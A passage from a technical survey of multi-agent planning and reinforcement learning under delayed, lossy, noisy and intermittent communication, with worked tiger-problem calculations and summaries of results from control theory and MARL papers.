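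The agents must also agree on whether the exchange finished in time. Otherwise one agent might take the joint action while its partner follows the prescription. Spaan and colleagues assume synchronized clocks but do not specify how the agents complete an exchange, and they refer readers to Halpern and Moses for the difficulties. Their model therefore covers late exchanges when every agent knows whether the exchange finished in time, but not when only the receiver knows.

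### Computing the mixed value function

For a constant p₀, this value function is piecewise-linear and convex, so POMDP methods apply here too. Both F₀ and F₁ have that shape whenever the next step's value function does, and adding them with fixed weights preserves it.

The basic operation, called a backup, builds a new vector for joint action a that suits a given belief b:

1. Project the vectors for the next step back by one step, as the exact solvers do.
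2. For each joint observation, pick the projected vector with the highest value at b, and add up the chosen vectors. Call the result f₀.
3. For each joint prescription γ, do the same using only vectors that start with the joint action γ(o). Keep the sum for the best prescription, and call it f₁.
4. Combine them into v(s) = R(s, a) + p₀(s, a) · f₀(s) + (1 − p₀(s, a)) · f₁(s).

If p₀ is 1 everywhere, this is the ordinary POMDP backup, and if p₀ is 0 everywhere, it is the backup for a one-step delay. The third step takes most of the time, so planning for an uncertain delay takes about as long as planning for a fixed one. In the experiments, the solver performed backups only at a sample of beliefs.

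The probability p₀(s, a) is the average of f(w; s′) over the states s′ that the action may lead to. It may depend on the state and the action, as when robots have a better link if they stand close together. A completed exchange is then also evidence about where the robots are, but the belief update uses only the observations. The proof that the value function keeps its shape also treats the weights as constants. When the weights depend on the state, the method is therefore better seen as an approximation, even if no exchange is more than one step late.

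### Acting through a longer outage

When an exchange is two or more steps late, the agents act like Dec-Comm agents that can't communicate. They choose the joint action with the highest average Q over the joint histories that could have followed their last complete exchange. When contact returns, they send everything they have observed since that exchange.

This rule is open-loop, so agents ignore their new private observations until communication resumes. Spaan and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is crude if delays are usually longer than one step.

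*Towards Optimal Performance and Action Consistency Guarantees in Dec-POMDPs with Inconsistent Beliefs* (2025) also plans open-loop for agents that have received different data. Each agent calculates the joint action sequence separately, with formal guarantees that the sequences match. The algorithm estimates the distribution of the reward that the team may lose because it lacks the full data, which agents could use to decide when to communicate. In a simulated fire-detection task, it did better than existing open-loop planners.

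### What misjudging the channel costs

Spaan and colleagues tested their model on several two-agent problems in which exchanges were at most one step late. At horizon 20, the value rose steadily with p₀ on all of them. Prompt exchanges raised it a lot on the tiger problem, but on a small grid-meeting problem it stayed close to 5.9 for every p₀.

Most of the other tests use a problem called Meet in Corner. Two robots start in one corner of a ring-shaped corridor and must both reach a goal in another corner. They can move clockwise or counterclockwise, and each move works 80% of the time. A robot can tell when it has reached the goal, but everywhere else it gets the same observation. When both have arrived, they must declare this together to earn a reward of 10. If they declare too early, or not together, each robot incurs a penalty of 1.

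The first of these tests checked what happens if the planner is wrong about the channel. Policies computed for p₀ = 1, 0.5 and 0 were each simulated on channels with true values from 0 to 1. The policy that assumed perfect communication performed very badly when no exchange finished in time. The policy for 0.5 performed well at every true value. The paper shows both results only as curves for one map, so 0.5 isn't necessarily a safe guess elsewhere. Still, the results suggest that planning for some failures matters more than knowing exactly how often they will occur.

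The second test made communication delay depend on position. It used a smaller map with horizon 10, and each move carried a penalty of 0.1 clockwise or 0.15 counterclockwise. When delay was the same everywhere, the robots went clockwise and earned 5.73 if exchanges were always prompt, or 2.61 if they were always late. When exchanges were always late on the clockwise route and always prompt elsewhere, the robots went counterclockwise and earned 5.22. That is a loss of 0.51 compared with prompt exchanges everywhere, far smaller than the 3.12 lost when exchanges were late everywhere.

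This is an early example of agents planning their movements around the channel. It is an exception to the claim by Al-Husseini and colleagues that agents' actions don't affect their future ability to coordinate in existing models of delayed and other imperfect communication. The claim is true of most of these models.

The last test used six channels with delays of up to three steps. They ranged from one where 80% of exchanges were prompt and the rest one step late, to one where 60% were prompt, 20% were one step late, and 10% each were two and three steps late. The new method beat a baseline on all six. But the baseline differed from the new method in two ways, and the test can't separate their effects. The baseline used the value function for perfect communication, and it stopped reacting to private observations as soon as an exchange was one step late.

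### Packet loss in control systems

Control engineers have studied the role of acknowledgements in systems where the states and actions are real numbers. Schenato, Sinopoli and colleagues, in *Foundations of Control and Estimation over Lossy Networks*, consider a single controller with two unreliable links. One carries measurements to the controller, and the other carries its commands to a motor or valve. When a command u goes missing, the device does nothing for that step. The system follows

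x′ = Ax + νBu + noise,

where x is the state and ν is 1 if the command arrived and 0 if it didn't. The aim is to keep a quadratic cost low, so that large deviations and large commands are expensive.

If the device acknowledges every command, the controller knows ν and can account for the command's effect exactly. Its uncertainty about the state then doesn't depend on its commands, so engineers can design the state estimator and the controller separately. The best command is a linear function of the estimated state.

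Without acknowledgements, the controller doesn't know whether its last command took effect, and this matters more for larger commands. In one dimension, if commands arrive with probability p, a command u adds p(1 − p)B²u² to the variance of the controller's prediction. Each command therefore affects both the system and the controller's uncertainty about it. Schenato and colleagues give a one-dimensional example in which the best command is no longer a linear function of the estimate. It is linear only if the measurements reveal the whole state without noise, and even then the estimator and the controller can't be designed separately.

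In an unstable system, deviations grow unless the controller corrects them. If a deviation grows by 10% per step, no controller can keep the expected cost bounded unless each link delivers more than 1 − 1/1.1², or about 17%, of its packets. With acknowledgements, the two links have separate thresholds. Without them, the delivery rate one link needs depends on the other link's rate, and the system is stable over a strictly smaller range of delivery rates.

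The simple solution no longer applies when some acknowledgements are lost. Garone, Sinopoli and Casavola show in *LQG Control Over Lossy TCP-like Networks With Probabilistic Packet Acknowledgements* that the best control rule is then nonlinear.

These systems have one decision-maker. Ouyang, Asghari and Nayyar (2016), in *Optimal Local and Remote Controllers with Unreliable Communication*, study a team of two controllers. The local controller sees the exact state and sends it at every step to the remote controller over a channel that drops each message with probability p. The remote controller's acknowledgements always arrive. Both controllers then act on the same system.

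The local controller knows the state and everything the remote controller knows, so the common information is exactly what the remote controller knows. The coordinator's belief θ is a distribution over the current state. When a message arrives, θ puts all its probability on one state. When the channel drops a message, both controllers compute the new θ from the previous θ and the rules they are following.

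A prescription for the local controller is a function on a continuous range of states, so the coordinator has infinitely many to choose from. Ouyang and colleagues make this manageable by splitting the local action into two parts. The first depends only on common information, and the second is a correction that averages to zero under θ. In one dimension, with m and v as the mean and variance of θ, the lowest expected cost has the form

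V(θ) = P·m² + P̃·v + e,

where P, P̃ and e are numbers that the designer can compute in advance, working back from the last step. The remote action and the common part of the local action are both proportional to m. The correction is proportional to x − m, the part of the state that the remote controller doesn't know about.

The calculation of P̃ weights the future after a delivery by 1 − p and the future after a loss by p, much as Spaan and colleagues weight prompt and late exchanges. Linear rules are optimal here because both controllers always know which messages arrived. They aren't generally optimal for such teams, since the local controller's actions affect what the remote one will later observe. *Optimal Infinite Horizon Decentralized Networked Controllers with Unreliable Communication* (2018) treats the same arrangement over an infinite horizon, again with perfect acknowledgements.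 *Optimal local and remote controllers with unreliable uplink channels* (2019) has two local controllers and describes every controller's knowledge of the state of each link as critical to the main result.

### Actions that serve as acknowledgements

A transmitter may not need acknowledgements if it can see what the receiver does. *On the Optimality of Implicit Feedback in Markov Decision Processes* (Planchon, Chiariotti et al., 2026) studies a transmitter that sees the state but can't act on it, and a receiver that acts but can't see the state. At each step, the transmitter can send the current state, but sending incurs a penalty. The channel may lose the message or the acknowledgement. A receiver that gets nothing can't tell whether the transmitter stayed silent or the message was lost.

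If either link is perfect, the transmitter always knows what the receiver knows. The receiver then needs only the last state it received and the time since, and the transmitter needs only those two facts and the current state. If both links can fail, the transmitter may not know what the receiver knows, and the best policy may depend on the whole history.

However, the transmitter in this model also observes the receiver's actions. Planchon and colleagues call a joint policy revealing if those actions always show whether the last message arrived. For example, a receiver might turn left if it learns that the path ahead is blocked, and go straight on otherwise. A revealing policy keeps the two agents synchronized without acknowledgements. The transmitter's view of the actions never fails, so it serves as a reliable return channel, which makes this result consistent with Halpern and Moses.

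They prove that if the best policy keeps the agents synchronized in this way, the short summary is enough for an optimal policy. They also give conditions under which revealing policies are optimal. These conditions are weaker if the receiver's actions don't influence the state. In their simulations, revealing policies were optimal far more often than the conditions guarantee.

A revealing policy can also require the receiver to choose a worse action. If the best response to a message is what the receiver would have done anyway, that response leaves the transmitter unsure whether the message arrived, and the receiver can signal receipt only by doing something else. The method also doesn't help when the agents make a single decision in the tiger problem, because an agent would learn what its partner received only after both had acted.

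### Learning to fill in missing messages

Researchers in multiagent reinforcement learning, where agents learn policies by trial and error, mostly ignore acknowledgements and instead help the receiver cope with missing or late messages. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication-Constrained Priors* (2025) describes several such methods. One randomly drops messages during training so that agents learn not to depend on them. Another reuses old messages when new ones fail to arrive, and a third learns how long to wait for late ones.

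Other methods predict what a missing message would have contained. *Value-Aware Prediction for Robust Multi-Agent Coordination Under Communication Loss* (Kafadar, Özaltun and colleagues, 2026) improves an earlier predictor called MARO. In its model, each agent receives another's observation with a probability set for that pair, so the model ranges from a Dec-POMDP with no communication to full sharing. MARO learns equally from all training experience, including random exploration and poor behavior that the agents later drop. The new version gives more weight to steps where the agents' actions turned out better than expected. In tasks where MARO's performance collapsed under heavy message loss, this raised average returns by more than 20% and reduced their variance by 64.7% on average. In the other tasks, the two performed about equally well.

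Hu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Retrofitting Multi-Agent Systems for Harsh Communication Environments via Latent Dynamics Prediction*, add a module called Herald to each agent in a team trained with perfect communication, leaving the team's policies unchanged. Herald predicts every missing message and how reliable each prediction is. It trains first on recordings with some messages deleted, then on runs in which its own predictions influence the team's actions.

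The tests use battles from the video game StarCraft II, with each agent controlling one unit. Each link loses 90% of its messages independently, so a gap lasts ten steps on average. These are the percentages of battles won, out of 1,000 per setting:

| Scenario | No loss | Herald | MATCH, another predictor | Reuse the last message | Leave out missing messages | No messages at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
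| 8m (8 agents) | 81.8 | 79.2 | 75.8 | 76.3 | 74.3 | 51.6 |
| 2s3z (5 agents) | 80.8 | 79.3 | 73.6 | 61.4 | 61.9 | 50.6 |
| 3s_vs_3z (3 agents) | 93.0 | 91.6 | 82.6 | 74.0 | 81.4 | 70.9 |
| 5m_vs_6m (5 agents) | 39.3 | 30.1 | 15.2 | 0.5 | 8.8 | 2.5 |
| corridor (6 agents) | 57.9 | 52.5 | 41.7 | 16.5 | 13.5 | 6.1 |

Herald keeps on average 92.1% of the win rate achieved without message loss, but only 77% on 5m_vs_6m. In that scenario, agents that reused old messages did worse than agents with no messages. The comparison with MATCH favours Herald somewhat, because MATCH is designed to train together with the team but here had to work with fixed policies.

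Herald partly fixes the weakness that Spaan and colleagues found in plans that assume perfect communication, without any new planning. But it doesn't create common information. Each agent predicts missing messages from the ones that reached it, so two agents may act on different predictions of the same message. The win rates include the effect of these mismatches but don't show how often they occur.

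## Messages that arrive altered

On a noisy channel, a message can arrive with the wrong content and still look like any other, whereas a receiver can notice when a message is lost.

A noisy channel is described by P(y | x), the probability that the receiver gets symbol y when the sender sent symbol x. The standard example is the binary symmetric channel, which carries one bit at a time and flips it with probability e:

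P(y | x) = 1 − e if y = x, and e if y ≠ x.

The channel is perfect when e is 0, and when e is one half, the received bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, independent of the bit sent.

*Decentralized Planning under Uncertainty for Teams of Communicating Agents* (Spaan, Gordon and Vlassis, 2006) puts such a distribution into a Dec-POMDP. Each agent sends a message as part of its action, and its teammates receive it as part of their next observation. The messages have no fixed meaning, so the planner chooses what they mean along with the rest of the policy. The model allows for noise, but the experiments don't include it. As with costly messages, the worst case is still as hard as the general Dec-POMDP, because a channel with e at one half carries no information.

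### Why nothing becomes common

When agent 1 sends x over a noisy channel and agent 2 receives y, neither agent knows the other's symbol. Agent 2 treats y as another private observation and weighs it with Bayes' rule, as it would a reading from an unreliable sensor. Mahajan and Teneketzis (2008), in *On the Design of Globally Optimal Communication Strategies*, point out that on such a channel neither side ever knows exactly what the other knows.

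The common information can therefore stay empty however many messages the agents exchange. In the tiger problem, after both agents listen once and exchange reports once, each agent's private information has four possible values, because it heard one of two sounds and received one of two reports. With a noisy channel, the planner must therefore choose among 6,561 joint prescriptions, more than the 81 for a team with no channel or the 9 for a team with a perfect one.

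### The tiger decision with flipped bits

Both agents have listened once and have one decision left. Each sends the other one bit reporting the sound it heard, and the channel flips each bit independently with probability e. As in the example with lost messages, an agent opens a door only if its own sound and the received report agree. The calculations for this decision, here and below, are not from the papers.

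- With probability (1 − e)², both reports arrive intact. The agents act as if they had shared everything, which is worth 12.815.
- With probability 2e(1 − e), exactly one report is wrong. One agent then opens a door while the other listens, whatever they heard, and the average reward is −7.5.
- With probability e², both reports are wrong. If the agents heard the same sound, both listen. If they heard different sounds, both open a door, and the doors are different. The average is −26.99.

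Together these give

V(e) = 12.815(1 − e)² − 15e(1 − e) − 26.99e².

The decision is worth 8.76 if e is 0.1 and 4.72 if e is 0.2. At these two noise levels, neither agent can do better by changing only its own action rule. Near e = 0.37 the value falls below −2, which the agents could earn by ignoring the channel and listening. (A more cautious pair that only ever opens the right-hand door stays above −2 slightly longer, until e is about 0.38.)

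The same action rule on a channel that loses messages instead of flipping them does much better:

| Share of messages affected | Lost | Flipped |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11.03 | 8.76 |
| 20% | 9.31 | 4.72 |
| 30% | 7.66 | 0.70 |
| 50% | 4.56 | −7.29 |

Flipping a fifth of the messages does about as much damage as losing half of them. When the two agents have heard the same sound, a flipped report has the same effect as a lost one, because the receiver sees a conflict and listens. The difference comes entirely from the 25.5% of cases in which they heard different sounds. In those cases, the receiver still listens if the report is lost, but if it is flipped, the two sounds appear to match and the receiver opens a door alone. The tiger is equally likely to be behind either door, so the average reward is −46. If both reports are flipped, the agents open different doors and lose 100.

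### What feedback restores

With noiseless feedback, the sender sees the symbol y that the receiver received. This gives the sender more information than an acknowledgement would. It also makes y common information, though the sender's observation is still private.

*Optimal causal coding*, which Walrand and Varaiya published in 1983, works out what the sender should do with this knowledge. A source moves from state to state at random, and the sender watches it and transmits one symbol per step over a noisy channel. The receiver has to estimate the current state immediately. In principle the sender's choice could depend on everything it has seen and sent. As Wood, Linder and Yüksel (2016), in *Optimal Zero Delay Coding of Markov Sources*, state the theorem, the sender needs only two things: the current state x and the belief π, which is the probability of each state given all the symbols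 received so far. Feedback lets the sender compute π exactly as the receiver does. It uses π to choose a rule Q that assigns a symbol to every state, and then sends Q(x). After the receiver gets y, both sides update the belief to

π′(x′) ∝ Σₓ P(y | Q(x)) · π(x) · P(x′ | x),

where P(x′ | x) is the probability that the source moves from x to x′.

This is the coordinator method again, with the received symbols as the common information, π as the coordinator's belief, and Q as a prescription. However, the theorem covers a receiver that only estimates. In a Dec-POMDP the receiver's actions also change the state, so the coordinator has to choose a prescription for them too.

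Walrand and Varaiya also show that the sender can sometimes do no better than transmit the current state unencoded. This holds when the source has as many states as the channel has symbols and the channel is suitably symmetric, as the binary symmetric channel is.

Without feedback, the sender has to replace π with a belief about what the receiver might remember. Mahajan and Teneketzis study an intermediate case, where the feedback is noisy and the receiver has limited memory. They find the best rules by working backwards from the last step. The computation grows linearly with the horizon but exponentially with the number of symbols, and they call solving the equations numerically "a formidable task".

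In the tiger problem, feedback that arrives before the decision tells each agent which report its partner received, so both agents know both received reports. If the reports match, both agents can open the door the reports indicate, regardless of what each agent heard. If the reports differ, each agent follows the earlier rule. This raises the value from 8.76 to 9.84 when e is 0.1, and from 4.72 to 5.88 when e is 0.2. The channel is as noisy as before, but the agents now share two pieces of weak evidence and can rely on each other to act on them.

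*Causal (Progressive) Encoding over Binary Symmetric Channels with Noiseless Feedback* (2021) restates Shannon's result that feedback doesn't raise the capacity of a memoryless channel, which is the highest rate at which it can carry data reliably. This doesn't rule out a benefit for the agents, because capacity describes long blocks of data, and the agents have only one bit each and a decision to make. Even in Shannon's setting, feedback can make errors fall faster as the code gets longer.

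### Designing the code and the plan together

Engineers usually handle noise separately from control. They add a code that corrects most errors, and the controller's designer then assumes a clean channel. Mahajan and Teneketzis note that a related separation, between compressing data and protecting it from noise, is no longer optimal when messages must be decoded immediately. Teams face two further difficulties.

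Repeating a message reduces errors but can take extra time. If each agent sends its bit three times and the receiver takes a majority vote, a flip rate of 0.2 falls to 0.104, and the expected value of the tiger decision rises from 4.72 to 8.60. This is a clear gain if all three copies fit into one step. If the channel carries only one bit per step, the agents have to wait two more steps, which they could spend listening for the tiger. Agents that listen three times and ignore the channel can expect 10.80 from the same final decision, so hearing new sounds is a better use of the time than resending an old one and acting on it alone.

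The second difficulty is that some errors do more harm than others. Suppose each agent sends its bit only twice. If the receiver guesses when the two copies differ, its error rate stays at 0.2, so the usual measure, the share of wrong bits, shows no improvement. If the receiver instead treats differing copies as a missing report and listens, wrong reports fall from 20% to 4%, while 32% go missing. The value of the decision rises from 4.72 to 5.80, because a missing report does less damage than a wrong one.

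### Learning to signal through noise

In *Effective Communications*, Tung, Kobus and colleagues (2021) made the channel part of the learning problem. At every step, each agent chooses an action and a signal, and observes its surroundings and the channel's output. The agents learn from the team's reward alone, so they must discover both what to say and how to protect it from noise.

The main test splits one robot into two agents: a guide that sees a grid with a treasure on it but can't move, and a scout that sees only the output of the channel and can move one or two squares in any of eight directions. The team receives −1 per step until the scout reaches the treasure, which is worth 10. The guide can use the channel 7 or 10 times per step. Tung and colleagues tried a binary symmetric channel, a channel that adds random noise to the signal, and one with occasional bursts of stronger noise.

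The baseline was an agent trained on the grid without a channel. Its chosen moves were then sent through a standard Hamming code, which turns the four bits that represent a move into seven and can correct any single flipped bit. One version gave similar moves similar codewords so that a decoding error would do less harm.

Agents that learned movement and signaling jointly reached the treasure in fewer steps than this baseline on all three channels. The advantage was larger when the noise came in bursts. In one run with a flip rate of 0.2, the channel flipped two of the seven bits, and the scout still made a move close to the best one. Joint learning increased the time to encode and decode a message by only about 13%, from 286 to 323 microseconds.

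This is weaker evidence for joint design than it seems. On the binary symmetric channel, a third scheme with no joint design beat both sets of learners by computing the shortest path exactly and sending each move through the same Hamming code. Tung and colleagues attribute the gap to the limits of their neural networks and the difficulty of learning from noisy signals. The test shows that joint learning beat separate learning, but not that it beat the best separate design.

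On the second channel, the team did best when the guide could send any real number, within a limit on average power, instead of just −1 or +1. The extra freedom helped most when the noise was strong. Based on capacity alone, we would expect the opposite, because the two kinds of signal have almost the same capacity when noise is strong and differ more when it is weak. Two channels with similar capacities can therefore improve a team's performance by quite different amounts.

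In a final test, the only task was to deliver a message correctly. Three learning algorithms improved on the Hamming code by averages of 1.24, 2.58 and 3.70 decibels.

Mostaani, Chatzinotas and colleagues (2018) tried joint learning before Tung and colleagues did. They trained two agents to reach a location at the same moment while reporting their positions over a noisy channel. Tung and colleagues object that agents trained without communication would have earned more reward on this problem, which is a useful warning about test problems that don't need the channel.

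More recent work mostly replaces grids with images and wireless hardware. *Task-Oriented Co-Design of Communication, Computing, and Control for Edge-Enabled Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) turns camera images into signals and trains the encoder and decoder so that the receiver chooses the right control action, even if it cannot reconstruct the image. *Agent-Native Task-Oriented Communication with Joint Token Compression Coding and Modulation* (2026) takes a similar approach with two agents, one of which sends a short sequence of learned tokens over a noisy link so that the other can complete a task. *Robust and Efficient Communication for Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) addresses limited bandwidth and noise by adding a term to a whole team's training objective that encourages agents to pack more information into their messages.

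Actions can also be the noisy channel. In *Actions Speak Louder Than Words* (2025), an agent encodes a message in its actions, and the channel's output is the resulting states, which depend partly on chance. The method starts from a control policy that earns enough reward, then learns a code that keeps decoding errors rare and produces actions statistically similar to the policy's. Sending more data this way generally reduces the reward.

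All these systems learn a code and a policy that work well together on average. They don't compute what the agents know in common, and they provide no bound on how far the team falls short of the best plan.

### Messages too short for an observation

Even an error-free channel may carry too few bits to convey everything an agent has observed, so the sender must choose which differences between its observations the message will preserve.

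Suppose both agents in the tiger problem have listened twice and each can send one error-free bit. If each sends its latest sound, the decision is worth 12.815. The agents do much better if each uses its bit to report whether it heard the tiger on the left both times. They then open the right-hand door if at least one of them did, and the left-hand door otherwise. By direct calculation this is worth 15.75, not far below the 17.02 they would get by sharing all four sounds.

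In *RAVEN*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) study how to choose which observations to distinguish in two-bit messages that arrive one step late. They show that a natural approach, giving two observations different symbols only if they change how good the receiver's actions are on average, can fail. For example, the sender might see either A or B. In one situation the receiver should go left after A and right after B, and in another it should do the reverse. Averaged over the two situations, A and B make no difference, so the sender would use the same symbol for both and the message would be useless.

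RAVEN compares A and B within each situation instead. The sender doesn't need to know which situation the receiver is in, because the receiver knows and can read the same symbol as "left" in one situation and "right" in another. One version sorts the sender's observations into 12 types and the receiver's situations into 12 groups. It checks all 611,501 ways of dividing the types among four symbols and picks the one that best preserves the differences between the receiver's actions.

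That version earned a higher return than all five recent methods it was compared with in seven of eight navigation settings. Removing the comparison within situations eliminated 83% of the gain from communication. A second version, which learns during play, raised the success rate in a pursuit game from 53.2% without communication to 96.0%.

Sun and colleagues assume that every symbol arrives intact. Short messages have little redundancy, so a single flipped bit would turn one valid symbol into another, and the receiver would have no sign of the error. It is an open question how much of the gain would remain on a noisy channel.

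### When agents misread each other

A message can also arrive intact but be misunderstood. Goldman, Allen and Zilberstein (2006), in *Learning to communicate in a decentralized environment*, give the example of NASA's Climate Orbiter, which crashed because two design teams used different units.

Misreading, unlike noise, is consistent. If both agents in the tiger problem always read "left" as "right", the formula above applies with e = 1, and the decision is worth −26.99. Repeating the message doesn't help, since the receiver misreads every copy the same way. But once the agents discover the mistake, they can correct it by swapping the two words, which wouldn't work for random flips. The decision is then worth the full 12.815.

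Allen, Goldman and Zilberstein, in *Learning to Communicate in Decentralized Systems*, describe how agents can discover what each other's words mean while they work. Each agent has its own vocabulary, messages are free and arrive intact, and the agents' pooled observations identify the state. An agent keeps a probability for each possible translation of its partner's words. At every step it goes through the following routine:

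1. It announces what it has observed and picks the most likely meaning of what the others have announced.
2. It chooses the best action for the state this implies, taking into account the actions that earlier agents in the order have announced, and announces its own.
3. After everyone has acted, it looks at its new observation and the team's reward, works out what the others probably saw and did, and adjusts its translations to match.

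The method relies on a condition that Allen and colleagues call suitability, which requires later observations and rewards to make the right meaning look more likely whenever an agent has picked the wrong one. If this holds and the agents have unlimited time, they eventually settle on a policy that is optimal for the states they encounter from then on. They may act far from optimally before that, because they never choose an action just to learn what a word means.

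In the experiment, two agents, each with a vocabulary of about 100 words, controlled pumps and valves in a factory. They took about 12,000 steps to understand each other completely, and for most of that time reward lagged behind language learning. After 2,900 steps they had learned 25% of the language but collected only about 6% of the run's total reward. After 6,200 steps the figures were 50% and 27%.

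Allen and colleagues do not consider noise. If an agent could misunderstand a word and the channel could also change it, the agent couldn't tell which had caused a bad outcome and would need many more examples to find out.

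## Links that come and go, and agents that act to restore them

On most of the lossy channels described so far, each message succeeds or fails independently, so agents can't use a failure at one step to predict what will happen at the next. An intermittent link tends to stay up or down from one step to the next. For example, a hill that blocks the link between two robots now will probably still block it at the next step.

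In the tiger problem, suppose both agents listen twice and then make one decision. (As before, tiger-problem calculations are not from the papers unless the text says so.) Both can see whether the link is up, and they share everything they have heard whenever it is. The decision is worth 17.02 if the link is up after the second round, 12.815 if it was up only after the first, and 9.19 if it was down both times. If the link is up half the time, independently at each step, the average is 14.01. If it is up half the time but keeps its state from one step to the next with probability 0.9, the average falls to 13.28, because the agents more often miss both chances to share.

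The link is also easier to predict when it tends to stay up or down. Suppose it was down for both rounds, and the agents can either decide now or first listen once more, which has a reward of −2. Deciding now is worth 9.19. After a third round, the decision is worth 18.68 if the link has returned and 10.80 if it hasn't. Listening again is therefore better if the link returns with a probability above about 0.05. If outages last 50 steps on average, that probability is only about 0.02, so the agents should act on what they have already heard.

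### Exchanges on a timetable

The simplest intermittent link opens at known times. For example, underwater robots might surface together every k steps to use their radios. Nayyar and colleagues analyse a version in which the agents share, after every k-th action, everything they have observed and done since the last exchange. Each agent then makes a new observation before it acts again, so the model with k = 1 is the same as a one-step delay rather than perfect sharing.

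The coordinator's belief covers the current state and whatever the agents have observed and done since the last exchange. Each agent's private information grows from one observation just after an exchange to k observations just before the next. In the tiger problem with k = 3, the number of joint prescriptions goes from 81 to 6,561 to about 43 million and back to 81. A team that exchanges every k steps can do at least as well as one with a fixed delay of k steps, because the delayed team always lacks its partners' last k observations. The complexity argument for a fixed delay also applies here, so the problem is PSPACE-complete for any fixed k.

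In 1997, Ooi and colleagues published a dynamic program that moves from one exchange to the next, choosing at each the rules for all k steps until the following one. The program by Nayyar and colleagues chooses them one step at a time. For the tiger problem with k = 3, the older program compares 9¹⁴ combinations, or about 23 trillion, in a single maximization. The newer one compares at most 43 million per maximization, but must repeat this for many intermediate beliefs. Both find the same optimal value, because the coordinator receives no information between exchanges that could change its plan.

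### A link that switches on and off

A timetable can't describe a link that fails unpredictably. One version of Sudhakara and colleagues' model covers such links by making the failure probability and the communication cost depend on a channel state e, which both agents can see and which evolves as a Markov chain. A link that is simply up or down has two states, with failure probabilities of 0 and 1.

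The coordinator's value function then needs e as an extra input. After any exchange, the expected remaining cost is

V⁺(b₁, b₂, e) = min over λ₁, λ₂ of [ expected cost of the actions + Σ P(e′ | e) · V(b₁′, b₂′, e′) ],

where λ₁ and λ₂ are the agents' action rules and the sum runs over the next channel states e′. The belief doesn't have to cover e, because everyone knows it. The agents can now postpone an exchange if the link is bad but likely to improve soon. The same paper's limits on the time between attempts can also produce a timetable, since setting the minimum equal to the maximum makes the attempts periodic. Its experiments all use a channel that never changes, so they don't show how much the agents gain by waiting for a better link.

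The method stays manageable because each agent in this model needs to remember only its current local state, not its whole private history. In the tiger problem, by contrast, agents have to remember what they have heard until an outage ends. After ten rounds without contact, each could have heard any of 1,024 sequences of sounds. The general problem with a Markov link is NEXP-complete, since it includes links that never come up. If only the receiver can tell whether the link is up, the agents also face the problems caused by missing acknowledgements.

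### Policies for any level of contact

A planner needs a model of the link, but a team may not know in advance how good its link will be. *Centralized Training with Hybrid Execution in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Santos, Carvalho and colleagues, 2022) uses the term hybrid execution for acting well at any level of communication. Its model, the hybrid POMDP, adds to the Dec-POMDP a matrix C that gives the probability of communication for each pair of agents. For any known C, the problem is an ordinary Dec-POMDP with larger observations, but in hybrid execution the agents don't know C and must do well on average over the matrices they might face.

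MARO is the predictor that Kafadar and colleagues later improved. During training, every agent sees every observation, and a neural network learns to predict how the observations change from one step to the next. At run time, each agent has its own copy and uses the network's predictions in place of any observations that fail to arrive.

In the main tests, the probability of contact was the same for every pair of agents and was drawn at random between 0 and 1 for each run. The table gives average returns for agents trained with a learning algorithm called QMIX. Higher numbers are better:

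| Task | Own observations only | Trained with full contact, zeros for missing data | Trained with random message loss | MARO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HearSee | −62.2 | −67.4 | −29.1 | −28.8 |
| SpreadXY, 2 agents | −177.8 | −201.2 | −154.5 | −145.7 |
| SpreadXY, 4 agents | −1,132.6 | −1,146.4 | −1,014.0 | −850.0 |
| SpreadBlindfold | −416.1 | −407.3 | −398.3 | −382.3 |
| Foraging | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.59 | 0.44 |

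The first four tasks make the agents depend on each other's observations. In HearSee, for example, one agent knows the goal's position but not its own, while the other sees both agents but not the goal. In four of the five tasks, agents that had trained with full contact and replaced missing messages with zeros did worse than agents that received no messages, though the difference was small in two of those tasks. MARO's network removed most of this weakness without training on message loss. It still did badly in the foraging task, where it had to rely almost entirely on predictions when contact was rare. Dropping messages at random during training raised its score there from 0.44 to 0.60.

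Santos and colleagues report that MARO did at least as well as every alternative in 22 of 24 combinations of task and learning algorithm. But their results include another clear loss for MARO, which scored 0.35 in the foraging task with the IQL algorithm, while training with random message loss scored 0.53.

These tests cover only part of what makes a link intermittent. The level of contact stays fixed throughout a run, but individual losses are independent, so long outages are rare unless the level is low. Every run begins with a complete exchange. In a further test, the probabilities changed every five steps and could differ between the two directions of a link. This made little difference to MARO, which scored −813.0 on the four-agent task with the MAPPO algorithm, compared with −827.4 in the main tests.

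Wojtala, Stefańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Enhanced Tutoring for Efficient Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, prepare agents to work without any contact. They train a team that communicates while training a second set of policies to imitate it using only each agent's own history. As training goes on, these silent policies choose a growing share of the team's actions. The communicating team also learns that the silent policies may take over at the next step, which should steer it away from plans that fail without contact. The silent policies eventually matched the communicating team on most of the hardest test maps. They also scored almost 100% on Hallway, a coordination task that, as far as the researchers know, no earlier method had solved without run-time communication.

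Neither approach is likely to suit every team. Wittner (2026) reviews the field in *Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, finds no method that is best for every problem, and calls for more robustness under realistic communication conditions.

### When only some of the agents can talk

A link can also lose capacity without failing completely. *Synthesis of Communication Policies for Multi-Agent Systems Robust to Communication Restrictions* (Soudijani and Dimitrova, 2025) studies teams of N agents in which only K can share details at any step. Each agent's state has a public part that the whole team always knows, such as its region, and a local part.

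At each step, a communication policy picks the K agents that may talk. It uses only public information, so every agent can work out which agents were picked. The chosen agents share their local states and select their actions together. Each of the others keeps an imaginary copy of its teammates' local states and acts on it. Karabag and colleagues introduced imaginary copies in 2022 for teams that lose contact temporarily or permanently.

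In one example, three robots have to reach their targets without colliding, and only two can talk at a time. Robots 1 and 2 each have a possible target at the top of the map and another at the bottom. If both go to the top, they need to talk only to each other, and robot 3 can ignore them. If both go to the bottom, all three have to coordinate at once. A plan that sends them to the top is therefore less vulnerable to the restriction.

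The method searches for such plans only among those that are optimal when everyone can talk. It favors action policies that need little information beyond what the communication policy allows, and the amount of extra information bounds how much performance the team can lose. Requiring plans to be optimal under full communication could be too strict for a team that rarely has it. Such a team might do better with a plan that is slightly worse when everyone can talk and much better when they can't, but the method excludes such plans.

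### Going back into range

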